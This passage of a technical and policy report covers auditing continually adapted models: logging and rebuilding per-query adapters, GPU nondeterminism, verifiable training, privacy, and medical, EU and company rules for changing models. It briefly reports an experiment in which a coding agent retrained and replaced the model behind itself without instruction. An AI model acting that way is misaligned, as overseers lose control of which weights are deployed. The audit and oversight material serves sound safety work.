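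A regression test can miss a loss in performance if it compares the updated model with the wrong earlier version. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained two self-driving planners on seven groups of road scenarios, one after another, and tested them in a simulator. For one planner, they compared the final driving score on each earlier group with the score just after the planner had learned that group. Over 12 runs, the average change was −0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, too small to distinguish from zero. But compared with the originally deployed version, the planner had lost 0.135. Almost all of this loss was already present when the planner had just learned each group, so a comparison starting at that point couldn't detect it. In the main runs, the first update alone accounted for 44 to 93 percent of the loss up to that point, depending on the training method.

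Many individual results also changed despite the near-zero average. On the earlier groups, the planner failed 116 scenarios that it had passed just after learning them, and passed 117 that it had failed then. An operator should therefore list the cases that the deployed model passes and the updated model fails, particularly if some of them are dangerous.

A test that takes little compute can approve a bad update. Li and colleagues also measured how closely the planner's proposed paths matched recorded human driving, without letting it drive in the simulator. By that measure, 6 of the 12 final versions were better than the deployed one, but all 12 scored lower than it in the simulator. The path test was still useful for detecting severe collapse, so an operator could run it often and save the simulator for release decisions.

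Testing only the final version can miss damage that happened along the way. One group of scenarios severely damaged the second planner whenever it learned through adapters with no other protection. When that group came last, the planner's driving score fell from 0.823 to 0.318. When it came fourth, the next update undid most of the damage, so the final score showed little of it. But midway through, the average error in the planner's paths had reached 12.6 metres, while the worst for a version that kept training on stored examples from earlier groups was 4.1 metres. If every version had been deployed, users would have received the damaged one. Li and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the worst stage as well as the last, and keeping one group of scenarios that the system never trains on.

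The operator can also test each proposed update and reject any that fails, as Lin and colleagues did with their trading agents. Strict acceptance rules halved the share of decisions that let in a harmful change, from 12.4 to 6.2 percent, but also made the agents miss improvements in 16.5 percent of decisions. With or without the strict rules, the acceptance tests matched results on new tasks only about 56 percent of the time, so the strict rules were safer mainly because they let through fewer updates.

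If a problem gets through, the operator can restore an earlier version. Lim and colleagues' selective resets do this automatically for the layers nearest the output. In one experiment, a more sensitive trigger improved accuracy even though it caused more unnecessary resets, because it interrupted biased updates early. An operator of a similar system might reasonably prefer a more sensitive trigger too.

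Restoring the base model helps only if the base model works. On the hardest stream, one of Lim and colleagues' unadapted classifiers was right 1.3 percent of the time. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) warns that resetting toward a model this inaccurate can do harm. It reports that, with a vision Transformer on the hard stream, every reset-based method did worse than ROID, which continually blends the adapted weights with the original ones. With the same kind of model, however, Lim and colleagues found that resets raised ROID's accuracy from 14.3 percent to between 25.7 and 28.1 percent. Their result for ROID without resets varied widely between streams, which may explain part of the disagreement.

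For a language model, the safest version to restore is usually the latest one that passed a full evaluation, which may fall somewhere between the base model and the version just before the alarm. The operator also has to find and remove the data that caused the problem, or the restored model may learn the same behaviour again.

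## Logging and rebuilding temporary adapters for later audit

An operator can restore or examine an earlier version of a model only if someone saved it. A service that resets the model after every query often saves nothing, so when an answer turns out to be harmful, the weights that produced it no longer exist.

Suppose a household-advice service runs on Llama 3 8B. For each question, it retrieves ten worked examples from a shared collection, trains a new adapter on them for ten steps, answers, and deletes the adapter. A user reads in one answer that bleach works better when mixed with an ammonia-based cleaner, a mixture that releases toxic gas. The user complains three weeks later. An engineer asks the base model the same question a hundred times and gets a correct warning every time. To find out what went wrong, the operator needs a replay, which means rebuilding the adapted variant from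 its records and running the original query again.

### What to save, and how much space it takes

The operator could save the adapter itself, the recipe that made it (the base model, data and settings), or the recipe together with a cryptographic hash of the adapter. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file of any size, and in the common SHA-256 format it is 32 bytes long. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

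Llama 3 8B has 32 layers. In each layer, the query matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the value matrix has 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns. A rank-16 adapter on both matrices therefore holds

32 × 16 × [(4,096 + 4,096) + (1,024 + 4,096)] = 6,815,744

numbers, or 13.6 MB at two bytes each. If the question, the answer and the ten examples come to about 20 KB of text, the daily totals for a million queries are:

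| Record | Per query | Per day | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 13.6 MB | 13.6 TB | Test the variant immediately, but not find out which data shaped it |
| Recipe | 20 KB | 20 GB | Rebuild the variant and change its data, but not confirm that the rebuilt version is the right one |
| Recipe and hash | 20 KB + 32 bytes | 20 GB + 32 MB | Rebuild the variant, change its data and recognise an exact match |

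Saving every adapter is expensive but feasible. If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, keeping 30 days of adapters would cost about $8,200 a month. Larger adapters would cost more. At the same rank, an adapter on all seven weight matrices in each layer would have about 42 million parameters, and a million such adapters would take up 84 TB.

Two research projects each saved a different part of this information. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) trained language models as tutors without fixing the random seed, so nobody can retrain exactly the same models, but the saved adapters reproduce every reported analysis. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of classifiers for unsafe prompts, kept detailed records of 437 runs but no weights. Its training gives slightly different results each time, even with the same seed, so a rerun reproduces the spread of scores but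 not the exact numbers. That is enough to check a conclusion about averages, but it may not be enough to explain a single output, such as one piece of advice about bleach.

A reasonable compromise is to save the recipe and hash for every query and the whole adapter for one query in a hundred, which adds 136 GB a day. The operator can then routinely rebuild those adapters to check whether the recipes work before one is needed to investigate an incident.

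### What the recipe has to contain

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Base model | A hash of the exact weights, including any adapter already in place |
| Data | The tokens of every training example, in order |
| Settings | Learning rate, number of steps, rank, scaling, layers and number format |
| Randomness | The seed, the type of random-number generator and its current position |
| Optimiser | Any running averages, the step counter and the learning-rate schedule |
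| Software | Versions of the code, libraries, drivers and kernels |
| Hardware | The type and number of chips, and whether other jobs shared them |
| Batching | The number and lengths of the sequences processed together |
| Answer | The full prompt, any tool results, the sampling settings and the text returned |

A log should identify a model by a hash of its weights, not just by its name. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) describes a check of adapters from a public website. Two of six adapters listed for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two of four candidates for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 failed. The failing Mistral adapters had weights of ordinary size, and only a check of the base model's version caught them.

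The optimiser is the part of the training software that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain gradient descent needs no memory of earlier steps, but AdamW, a popular optimiser, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. These start at zero for a fresh adapter, so the operator doesn't have to save them. If the service keeps its updates, a saved state has to include the averages, which take 54.5 MB at four bytes per number, four times as much as the adapter. In *ReplayAudit*, a system for checking outsourced fine-tuning, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) warn that leaving out the averages, the generator's state or the position in the data can change the rest of the run, even when the saved weights look plausible. A service that keeps its updates also needs the complete update history since the last saved state, in the order that the Control Map requires.

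A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models. Different kernels for the same operation can give slightly different results. *Determinism-Preserving GPU Spatial Sharing with Vitamin-E* (2026) explains that when several jobs share a GPU, a job's output may also depend on how much of the chip the others leave free.

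The software should read these details from the running machine instead of copying them from a configuration file. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* did this for the device, driver and library versions, and for the list of layers that received an adapter. Even so, the device name did not reveal that one run used a 48 GB board, because that board had the expected name.

### Why the same recipe can give different weights

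Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after each addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

GPUs split long sums among many cores, and different GPUs split them differently. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a GPU multiplies (65504, 1, −65504, 1) by (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001), entry by entry, and adds the products. The correct total is 0.002. An Nvidia A100 returns 0.0020, and an L40S returns 0.

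The order of addition can also change on a single GPU, depending on how busy the server is. A server normally processes several users' requests together in a batch. With a large batch, each core can add up a whole row of numbers by itself. Doing the same with a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and combine their partial totals. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

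*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, measures this effect. The researchers asked Qwen3-235B 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that.

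With kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. On the smaller Qwen3-8B, this change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds on the standard software to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar result for SGLang, a program for serving language models. In tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode gave only one in every test.

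These fixes make answers repeatable, but an adapter also depends on gradients, which the software computes in a backward pass through the network. As Thinking Machines notes, a common kernel for the backward pass of attention adds numbers in whatever order the cores finish, so two runs on the same GPU can differ. Another version avoids this but does 40 percent more arithmetic. A rounding difference in the first gradient changes the weights, which then alters every later gradient.

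Many training libraries offer a deterministic mode. In the experiments for *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, this mode made repeated runs identical and added no time at that scale, but the results differed from those of the default kernels from the first steps. The operator therefore has to turn it on in the live service. If an auditor turns it on only afterwards, every rebuild will produce the same adapter, but that adapter will differ from the one the service used.

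A deterministic mode also works only on matching machines. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) distinguish determinism, where a computation gives the same result each time on one machine, from reproducibility, where it gives the same bits on different hardware (*OPEN-1B*). The same random seed produces a different sequence of numbers on a CPU, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU. They solve this with a generator that computes the random number at each position directly from the seed and the position, so that every machine draws the same one.

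### Reproducing training on another machine

Research on checking someone else's training predates temporary adapters. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposes that a trainer periodically record the model's weights, along with the data used at each point, signatures of those data, and details such as the training settings. A verifier can then repeat parts of the run and compare the weights. The verifier has to accept a near match because different GPUs give slightly different results. Later researchers found ways to forge records that passed.

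Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed the need to accept a near match. They run each operation in 64-bit precision and round the result to 32 bits, which erases most differences between GPUs. Occasionally a value is so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one GPU rounds it up and another rounds it down. The trainer logs the rounding direction for such values, and the auditor copies it where needed. With this method, three types of GPU produced identical weights for GPT-2 and for an image classifier.

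The log for GPT-2 took 18 to 22 MB per training step, although the auditor needed only about 21 of its entries. *Proof-of-Learning* would have stored far more, 2.78 GB of weights per step. But even one step's log is larger than the 13.6 MB adapter in the bleach example, so an operator of that service would do better to save the adapter.

Another approach is to compute every sum in the same order on all hardware. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, built a library that does this. LoRA training of an 8-billion-weight Llama model took 126 percent longer with the library than with standard software, and generating answers took 98 percent longer. The library was limited to 32-bit numbers and one GPU. Donaghy and colleagues, from the same company, Gensyn, have since extended the approach to a cluster of GPUs and trained a model with 1.6 billion weights. Anyone can repeat any step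 of that training on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and check that the result matches to the last bit.

Badash and colleagues' method requires no changes to the live system and leaves the extra work to the auditor. They used chosen inputs to find out how three generations of Nvidia GPU round and add, then wrote a program that reproduces this arithmetic on an ordinary processor. It reproduced large matrix multiplications exactly in every test. The auditor needs to know only which GPU did the original work, which is a good reason to include the GPU type in the recipe. The program covers only matrix multiplication, so the auditor would still need a way to reproduce the other operations exactly.

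The most direct evidence on rebuilding adapters comes from Xia and colleagues, who repeated 2,100 steps of LoRA training on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They used deterministic kernels and a matching GPU, and every step matched the original exactly. At 7 billion weights, recording slowed training by 13 to 50 percent, with the largest slowdown on the longest texts. Nearly all of this came from the deterministic kernels, since hashing the training state added at most 0.74 percent to the time per step.

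Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, went back to near matches so that the auditor could use different hardware. The table compares the costs of the four approaches tested on training:

| Work | What the auditor needs | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Another GPU and the rounding log | 20–40% |
| Arun and colleagues | Hardware that the library supports | 126% (LoRA, 8 billion weights) |
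| Jin and colleagues | A protected area of a processor, and a tolerance | 11–36% (full fine-tuning, 8 and 14 billion weights) |
| Xia and colleagues | The same type of GPU and the same software | 13–50% (LoRA, 7 billion weights) |

A slowdown in the adaptation step alone may matter little to a service that already spends most of its time generating text. The operator also has to keep some GPUs of each old type for as long as it keeps the records, or switch to a method that works across hardware.

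Researchers designed most of these checks for long training runs, where an auditor can practically repeat only a sample of the steps. When an adapter is trained in only ten steps, the auditor can repeat them all and sample queries instead. If 1 percent of a service's records are wrong, rebuilding 300 adapters chosen at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one wrong record.

### Storing an update history as seeds and single numbers

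Some training methods need hardly any storage because they never compute a full gradient. MeZO, a fine-tuning method from 2023, draws a random direction z in weight space from a seed, moves the weights a small distance ε forwards and then backwards along it, and measures the loss L both times:

g = [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] / 2ε

θ_new = θ − ηgz

The number g estimates how steeply the loss rises in the direction z. If the two losses are 2.301 and 2.299 and ε is 0.001, then g is 1. The direction z has one entry for every trainable weight, but the seed can regenerate it, so the complete record of a step is the seed and g.

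Each step takes 12 bytes, eight for the seed and four for g, so a ten-step history takes 120 bytes and a 10,000-step history would take 120 KB. A million ten-step histories take 120 MB, compared with 13.6 TB for the adapters themselves.

Rebuilding is also simpler than with ordinary training. The auditor generates each z, multiplies it by ηg and subtracts the result from the weights, without running the model or reading the user's data. Each weight is calculated separately in a few steps, so there are no long sums whose results could change with the order of addition. Exact agreement still requires the same random-number generator and the same rounding rules. Donaghy and colleagues explain, for example, that some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice.

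One random direction among millions gives a very noisy estimate of the gradient, so these methods usually need many more steps than ordinary training. An operator can't convert an ordinary gradient update into this form afterwards. The short record is enough to rebuild the adapter, but an auditor still needs the original data to check that g was correct or to find which example caused the harm.

### An audit from complaint to cause

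In the bleach case, the auditor first retrieves the record and checks that nobody has altered it since the answer. Xia and colleagues protect records by linking them in a chain. Each record's hash also covers the previous record's hash, so changing an old record changes every later hash. If the operator gives the latest hash to an outside party each day, the auditor can detect a change made on Friday to Tuesday's record.

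A record can be false before it is sealed. In one test, Xia and colleagues planted a record falsely reporting that a training step had changed the weights by zero. Its seal was valid, but the audit rejected it after a separate program repeated the step and measured a change of about 0.085.

The auditor next loads the base weights, checks their hash, restores the recorded seed and settings, and trains on the ten examples in the original order. If the new adapter's hash matches the recorded hash, the auditor has the weights that generated the response to the user.

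If the hashes differ, the cause may be tampering, but a library update, a different GPU or a missing setting would have the same effect. The auditor can narrow down the cause if the service also stored a hash after each of the ten steps, which takes 320 bytes. Arun and colleagues use this method to settle disputes between two companies that report different results for the same training job. They find the first step at which the hashes differ, then the first operation within that step, and repeat only that operation.

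A hash can't show how close two adapters are, because a tiny difference changes it as completely as a large one. To accept a near match, the auditor needs the saved adapter, or at least a sample of its numbers, and can then calculate the relative error:

‖rebuilt − saved‖ / ‖saved‖

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The auditor can set the tolerance by rebuilding adapters known to be correct and measuring how much they vary.

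A tolerance can also hide deliberate changes. Jin and colleagues looked for the smallest changes that would flip a model's output. When they recomputed the model's internal activations in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the rounding errors were often as large as these deliberate changes, so no threshold could separate the two. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and the deliberate changes could be detected. Changes to the weights were easier to detect because, even in bfloat16, successful attacks needed changes far larger than the rounding error. These results came from ordinary models, whereas Bakman and colleagues' fragile models lost their safeguards after one small gradient step. A tolerance that is safe for an ordinary model might therefore be too loose for a fragile one.

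After rebuilding the adapter, the auditor runs the original query. If the service used fixed-order kernels and recorded its sampling settings, the harmful answer should reappear word for word. If it didn't do both, a different answer doesn't prove that the rebuilt adapter is wrong, as the 80 different answers about Feynman's life show. The auditor can then generate many answers and count how often the harmful advice appears.

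To find the cause, the auditor repeats the query under different conditions. Suppose that, out of 100 answers in each case, the number recommending the mixture is:

| Condition | Answers recommending the mixture |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt adapter | 83 |
| Base model, question only | 0 |
| Base model with the ten examples in the prompt | 4 |
| Adapter trained without example 7 | 1 |
| Adapter trained without any one of the other nine | 79 to 86 |

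The base model rarely gives the advice even with the examples in its context, so the adapter gives it because it was trained on them. Example 7 was essential. The auditor should replace the removed example with a neutral one of similar length. Otherwise the adapter would get fewer training steps, and that could explain the result instead of the missing content.

Removing one example at a time can miss a cause that appears twice. If examples 3 and 7 were near copies, either might be enough to produce the harmful advice, so removing just one would change little. The auditor would have to remove examples in groups. Ten examples have only 1,024 possible subsets, so the auditor could try them all, but a service that trains on hundreds of documents would need a more selective search.

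The operator can also search the recipe log for example 7 to find every other query whose adapter was trained on that text, test those variants, and warn the users who received similar advice. This search wouldn't be possible if the operator had saved only the adapters.

### Linking the answer to an evaluated model

An auditor may rebuild the adapter perfectly and still not know whether the base model is the one described in the developer's safety report. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 review of public documentation from seven model developers and six hosting companies, found that none of the 13 documented a full chain from the evaluated model to the one that users reach. That chain would need a version number for the evaluated model, one that users can see when they call the service, and a clear rule for when a change in behaviour requires new tests. The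 researchers also probed live services and found that behaviour varied with the language of the request, between hosts of DeepSeek V3, and over time.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a separate review of nine developers and seven hosts. All nine developers give their models some kind of version label, and seven publish numerical safety results. But none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request is the one in the safety report. For instance, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 covers "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't match them to the dated versions offered through its API, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases.

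Both reviews cover only what companies publish, and some companies may keep better records internally. Providing the missing link isn't technically difficult. Replicate, one of the hosts in Abraham and Bucknall's review, identifies each deployed version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Anyone who records the hash during a test can later confirm that the service is running the same files.

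A service that adapts for each query could do something similar by returning three hashes, 96 bytes in total, with every answer: one for the base model, one for the adaptation software and its settings, and one for the adapter. The user in the bleach case would then have had evidence of which weights gave the advice, and the operator couldn't have substituted another record afterwards.

The records must also cover undeclared updates. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes an experiment in which a coding agent, asked to fix an application, retrained and replaced the model behind both the application and itself without being told to. A log written only by the approved adaptation software would miss such a change, so the serving software should hash the weights it actually loads and reject any without a matching record.

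### Privacy, deletion and access

A useful recipe for rebuilding an adapter contains whatever the model trained on, which may be a user's contract, medical history or private messages. Saving only the adapter still carries a privacy risk. Irregular showed that a retrained model could absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the source. Operators should therefore protect saved adapters, and the short histories of seeds and numbers from which someone could rebuild them, as carefully as the training text.

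Even a hash can reveal private information. If someone knows every word of a document except a six-digit account number, they can hash all million possibilities and see which one matches. Xia and colleagues prevent this by adding a long random number, called a salt, to the document before hashing. Nobody can test guesses without knowing the salt, so the operator should store it with the private record and delete both together.

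Keeping logs can also conflict with duties to delete data. Under the European Union's data protection law, for example, people can often require a company to erase their personal data, with exceptions such as legal claims. Once the operator deletes the training text, nobody can rebuild the adapter from its recipe, and the remaining hash shows only that some adapter existed. The operator has to choose a retention period that gives users time to complain, and suspend deletion for the few records under investigation. In the bleach case, under a two-week limit, the operator would have deleted the evidence a week before the complaint. Encrypting each record with its own key makes deletion easier, because destroying the key also makes every backup copy unreadable.

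Deleting a person's data is much harder if the service keeps its updates, because erasing their text from the log leaves its effect in the weights. The operator can't just subtract that person's update, because it also influenced the gradients of every later update. The reliable method is to return to the last state saved before the person's data arrived and repeat the later updates without that data. To do this, the operator would have to keep the data of everyone else who had used the service since then.

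Rounding errors can depend on batching, so to reproduce them the auditor may need to know how many requests the server processed together and how long they were. Recording those figures and filling the batch with dummy text is usually enough, so the log doesn't have to include other users' text. But if an update pools several users' examples into one gradient, the auditor needs all of those examples. Kernels whose results don't depend on batch size remove the need for dummy text, but they can't separate each user's contribution to a pooled gradient.

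Most staff who work with the logs don't need to read this material. Engineers can check hashes, versions and settings without seeing the text. The operator can require a second person's approval and a separate log entry before anyone opens the text. Rebuilt variants also need care, because auditing a harmful answer means recreating a model that gives harmful answers. The auditor should run that model on an isolated machine and delete it when the investigation ends, unless the law requires the operator to keep it.

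A company may not want outside auditors to see its base weights. Jin and colleagues address this with an enclave, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't tamper with unnoticed. The enclave repeats selected parts of the calculation on the company's premises, compares the results with the record, and gives the auditor only the outcome of that comparison. Their enclave had 16 GB of memory, so it checked the model a few layers at a time, and checking one recorded answer took 6 to 27 seconds for models with 8 and 14 billion weights. The service had to store 0.84 to 3.75 MB of intermediate results per answer, or up to 3.75 TB a day for a million daily queries. The method protects the company's secrets, but it confirms only that the calculation was correct. Someone must still be allowed to change the training data and run the model again to discover that example 7 caused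 the bad advice.

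## Laws and safety frameworks that approve a process of change

The rules on whether an operator must keep such records, or test adapted variants at all, are mostly written for fixed products. Medical regulators have worked longest on an alternative, in which the manufacturer describes future changes in advance and the regulator approves both the device and the plan for changing it.

### Change control plans for medical devices

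The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A manufacturer normally has to file a new submission to make a significant change. In April 2019, FDA proposed letting makers of machine-learning software describe planned changes in the original application. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022.

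FDA set out the details in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued the current version in August 2025. In both versions, FDA asks for a list of the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The guidance isn't binding, but once FDA approves a plan, it becomes part of the device's authorisation.

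In the 2024 version, FDA also asks whether a person or the software will install each change, how often changes will happen, and whether every copy of the device will change the same way. If each hospital or patient gets a different version, the manufacturer should explain which local conditions justify a change. A plan with all these details comes close to specifying an adaptation procedure.

The manufacturer has to set acceptance criteria in advance and test each changed version on data kept separate from the training data and generally collected at other sites. The FDA wants each new version compared with both the original device and the most recent modified version. The comparison with the original can catch slow drift.

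Suppose a company sells software that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays and has an approved plan to retrain it on new images. The rules would work roughly like this:

| What the company does | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Retrains as planned, and the new version meets the criteria | The company records the change and releases it |
| Retrains as planned, but the new version fails for a reason it can't resolve | The company records the failure and keeps the old version |
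| Retrains, but replaces the planned test with another | It probably needs a new submission |
| Relaxes the acceptance criteria in the plan | It generally needs a new submission |
| Extends the software to detect broken ribs | It needs a new submission, because the intended use has changed |

According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the current guidance keeps this logic, and a company that departs from its plan may be selling the device illegally.

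One company has used such a plan to update Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share without the disease that it clears). No patient's data could appear in both training and testing, and the new version could not do worse than the old one in subgroups of patients. The plan approved a process of change, but each release still had to pass a test as a fixed model.

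Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that researchers found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent. Only 72 percent of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: the changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a way of notifying users.

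### Can an authorised device learn continuously?

The FDA is willing to consider plans in which software installs its own updates, which it calls "continuous learning", and suggests that manufacturers limit what those updates can do. But devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation, according to *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), which names no device that learns continuously in use.

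*Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* describes a stricter rule in China, where the regulator does not allow a device to learn while in use. A manufacturer can retrain the device between releases, but needs a new review if performance changes by a statistically significant amount. Whether a change is significant depends heavily on the number of patients tested. A fall in sensitivity from 80 to 72 percent between separate groups of 100 sick patients would not be significant at the usual 5 percent level, but a fall from 80 to 78.8 percent between groups of 10,000 would be.

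The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, has tried to bring these approaches closer together. Its *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) accepts both automatic updates and versions adapted to one hospital or patient, and asks manufacturers to keep monitoring the cumulative effect of changes. But the document creates no legal rights, and IMDRF warns that some countries may not allow local versions.

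Regulators also do not specify which numbers should block an update. Afdideh and colleagues built AEGIS to show how a manufacturer could make that decision automatically. They tested it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and retrained the model ten times. After each round, AEGIS tested the new version on the same 4,067 patients and separately checked whether the version already in use was at risk.

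In the seventh round, sensitivity was 0.702, which was above the fixed minimum but 0.021 below the original model's 0.723. AEGIS allowed a fall of only 0.015, so it sent the update to clinicians for review. In the tenth round, deliberately corrupted data cut sensitivity to 0.428. AEGIS rejected the update and raised an alarm about the version in use, which had failed on the same data.

The ninth update passed. Sensitivity had risen to 0.824, but specificity had fallen from the original 0.933 to 0.856, so the share of patients without sepsis who would get a false alarm had more than doubled, from 6.7 to 14.4 percent. The thresholds were only illustrative, and a hospital might accept this trade-off. Still, the case shows that an approved plan can allow large changes when one of its limits is loose.

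All these methods test a new version before patients depend on it. A system that trains an adapter for each patient would have to run the test after training and before answering. With 500 patients a day, running the AEGIS test set for each would take about 2 million test cases a day. A manufacturer could instead test a large sample of adapted variants before release and use proven limits or simple checks for the rest. FDA guidance suggests boundaries for automatic updates, which could allow this approach, but it doesn't say how many variants would need testing.

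A manufacturer could also test the device while it learns, because a test of one version can't show how the learning rule will respond to the next hospital's patients. A trial could give several copies different streams of patient data, let them update, and measure the average and worst results. For a device that keeps its updates, this would be a medical version of the sandbox that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose.

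Language models would make this problem harder for FDA. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2026 that the agency did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI. In August, FDA asked for public comment on how to regulate such devices. According to Goryachev (2026) in *AI Medical Devices Keep Changing After Clearance*, FDA acknowledges in its discussion paper that the existing approval framework suits software that stops changing.

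### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, exempts planned changes to "high-risk" systems from reassessment. These systems include those used in hiring, credit and medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, and the Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

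Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed that description must be. A provider of hiring software might write only that the model "will adapt to each employer's decisions", but an assessor couldn't test the learning procedure unless the provider also listed the permitted data, learning rate, number of steps and lowest acceptable accuracy.

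The Act also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. Suppose the hiring software ranks graduates of one college too low. Employers then interview fewer of them, and the software learns from those decisions that employers don't want them. Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible. Testing the original weights can't establish compliance, because the loop appears only once the system's outputs affect its training data.

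High-risk systems must also record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks or substantial modifications. Providers and users generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That would cover a complaint that arrives after three weeks, but the Act doesn't explicitly require logs that allow someone to rebuild the weights behind an answer. A provider might therefore meet the logging duty and still be unable to replay a harmful answer. A household-advice service like the one in the bleach example would probably not count as high-risk.

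None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed them. They will apply to stand-alone systems, including hiring software, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. They will apply to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

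Medical devices must also comply with the EU's separate device law, which has no equivalent of the FDA's change control plans. Manufacturers often sell static models in Europe because reassessment costs so much, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. The reform would introduce such plans, but only for changes that a manufacturer can foresee when applying.

### General-purpose models

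The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Providers must keep their technical documentation up to date, and providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a provider's further training of its model as part of that model's life cycle, so an update doesn't automatically create a new model with its own duties.

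Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, they should update a model's risk report when they have reason to think that the model's risks may no longer be acceptable, for example because further training has materially changed its capabilities. If the company made the change deliberately, it should finish the new assessment before release. Companies should also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

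These rules apply to a model over time, but they don't specify how to assess an update that lasts for only one answer. A developer could reasonably treat turning on test-time training as a deliberate change and assess the whole procedure before release, but a less careful developer could argue that each adapter is too small to matter. Under the Commission's guidelines, another company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Training an adapter for one query would use a tiny fraction of that, even if the adapter removed the model's safeguards.

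### Company safety frameworks

The leading developers also have their own rules about when to test a model for dangerous capabilities. They revise these rules regularly, so the 2025 versions described here may no longer be in force.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 called for a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. This applied if the model improved on automated tests by as much as it would with four times the effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. It also applied after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out capability. Anthropic used calendar time for the second trigger because it had no good way to measure the effect of those improvements.

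OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 came closer to covering a learning procedure. It applied to significant changes to how OpenAI deployed an existing model, such as turning on fine-tuning, that meant the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applied. It also covered smaller updates that brought unexpectedly large gains in capability.

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models again after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 framework required another risk assessment when a later version of a model had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better.

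None of these versions had a specific rule for per-query weight updates. OpenAI's wording about turning on fine-tuning would arguably require an assessment when test-time training was first switched on, but OpenAI did not specify how many adapted variants to test or how to choose them. Triggers based on capability have another weakness, because tests of the base model would not have shown the gain that Yuksekgonul and colleagues produced by training gpt-oss-120b on a single programming problem.

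### Barez's proposals

In the essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that described CodeBot, Barez suggests four ways to regulate models that keep learning but says none is fully developed.

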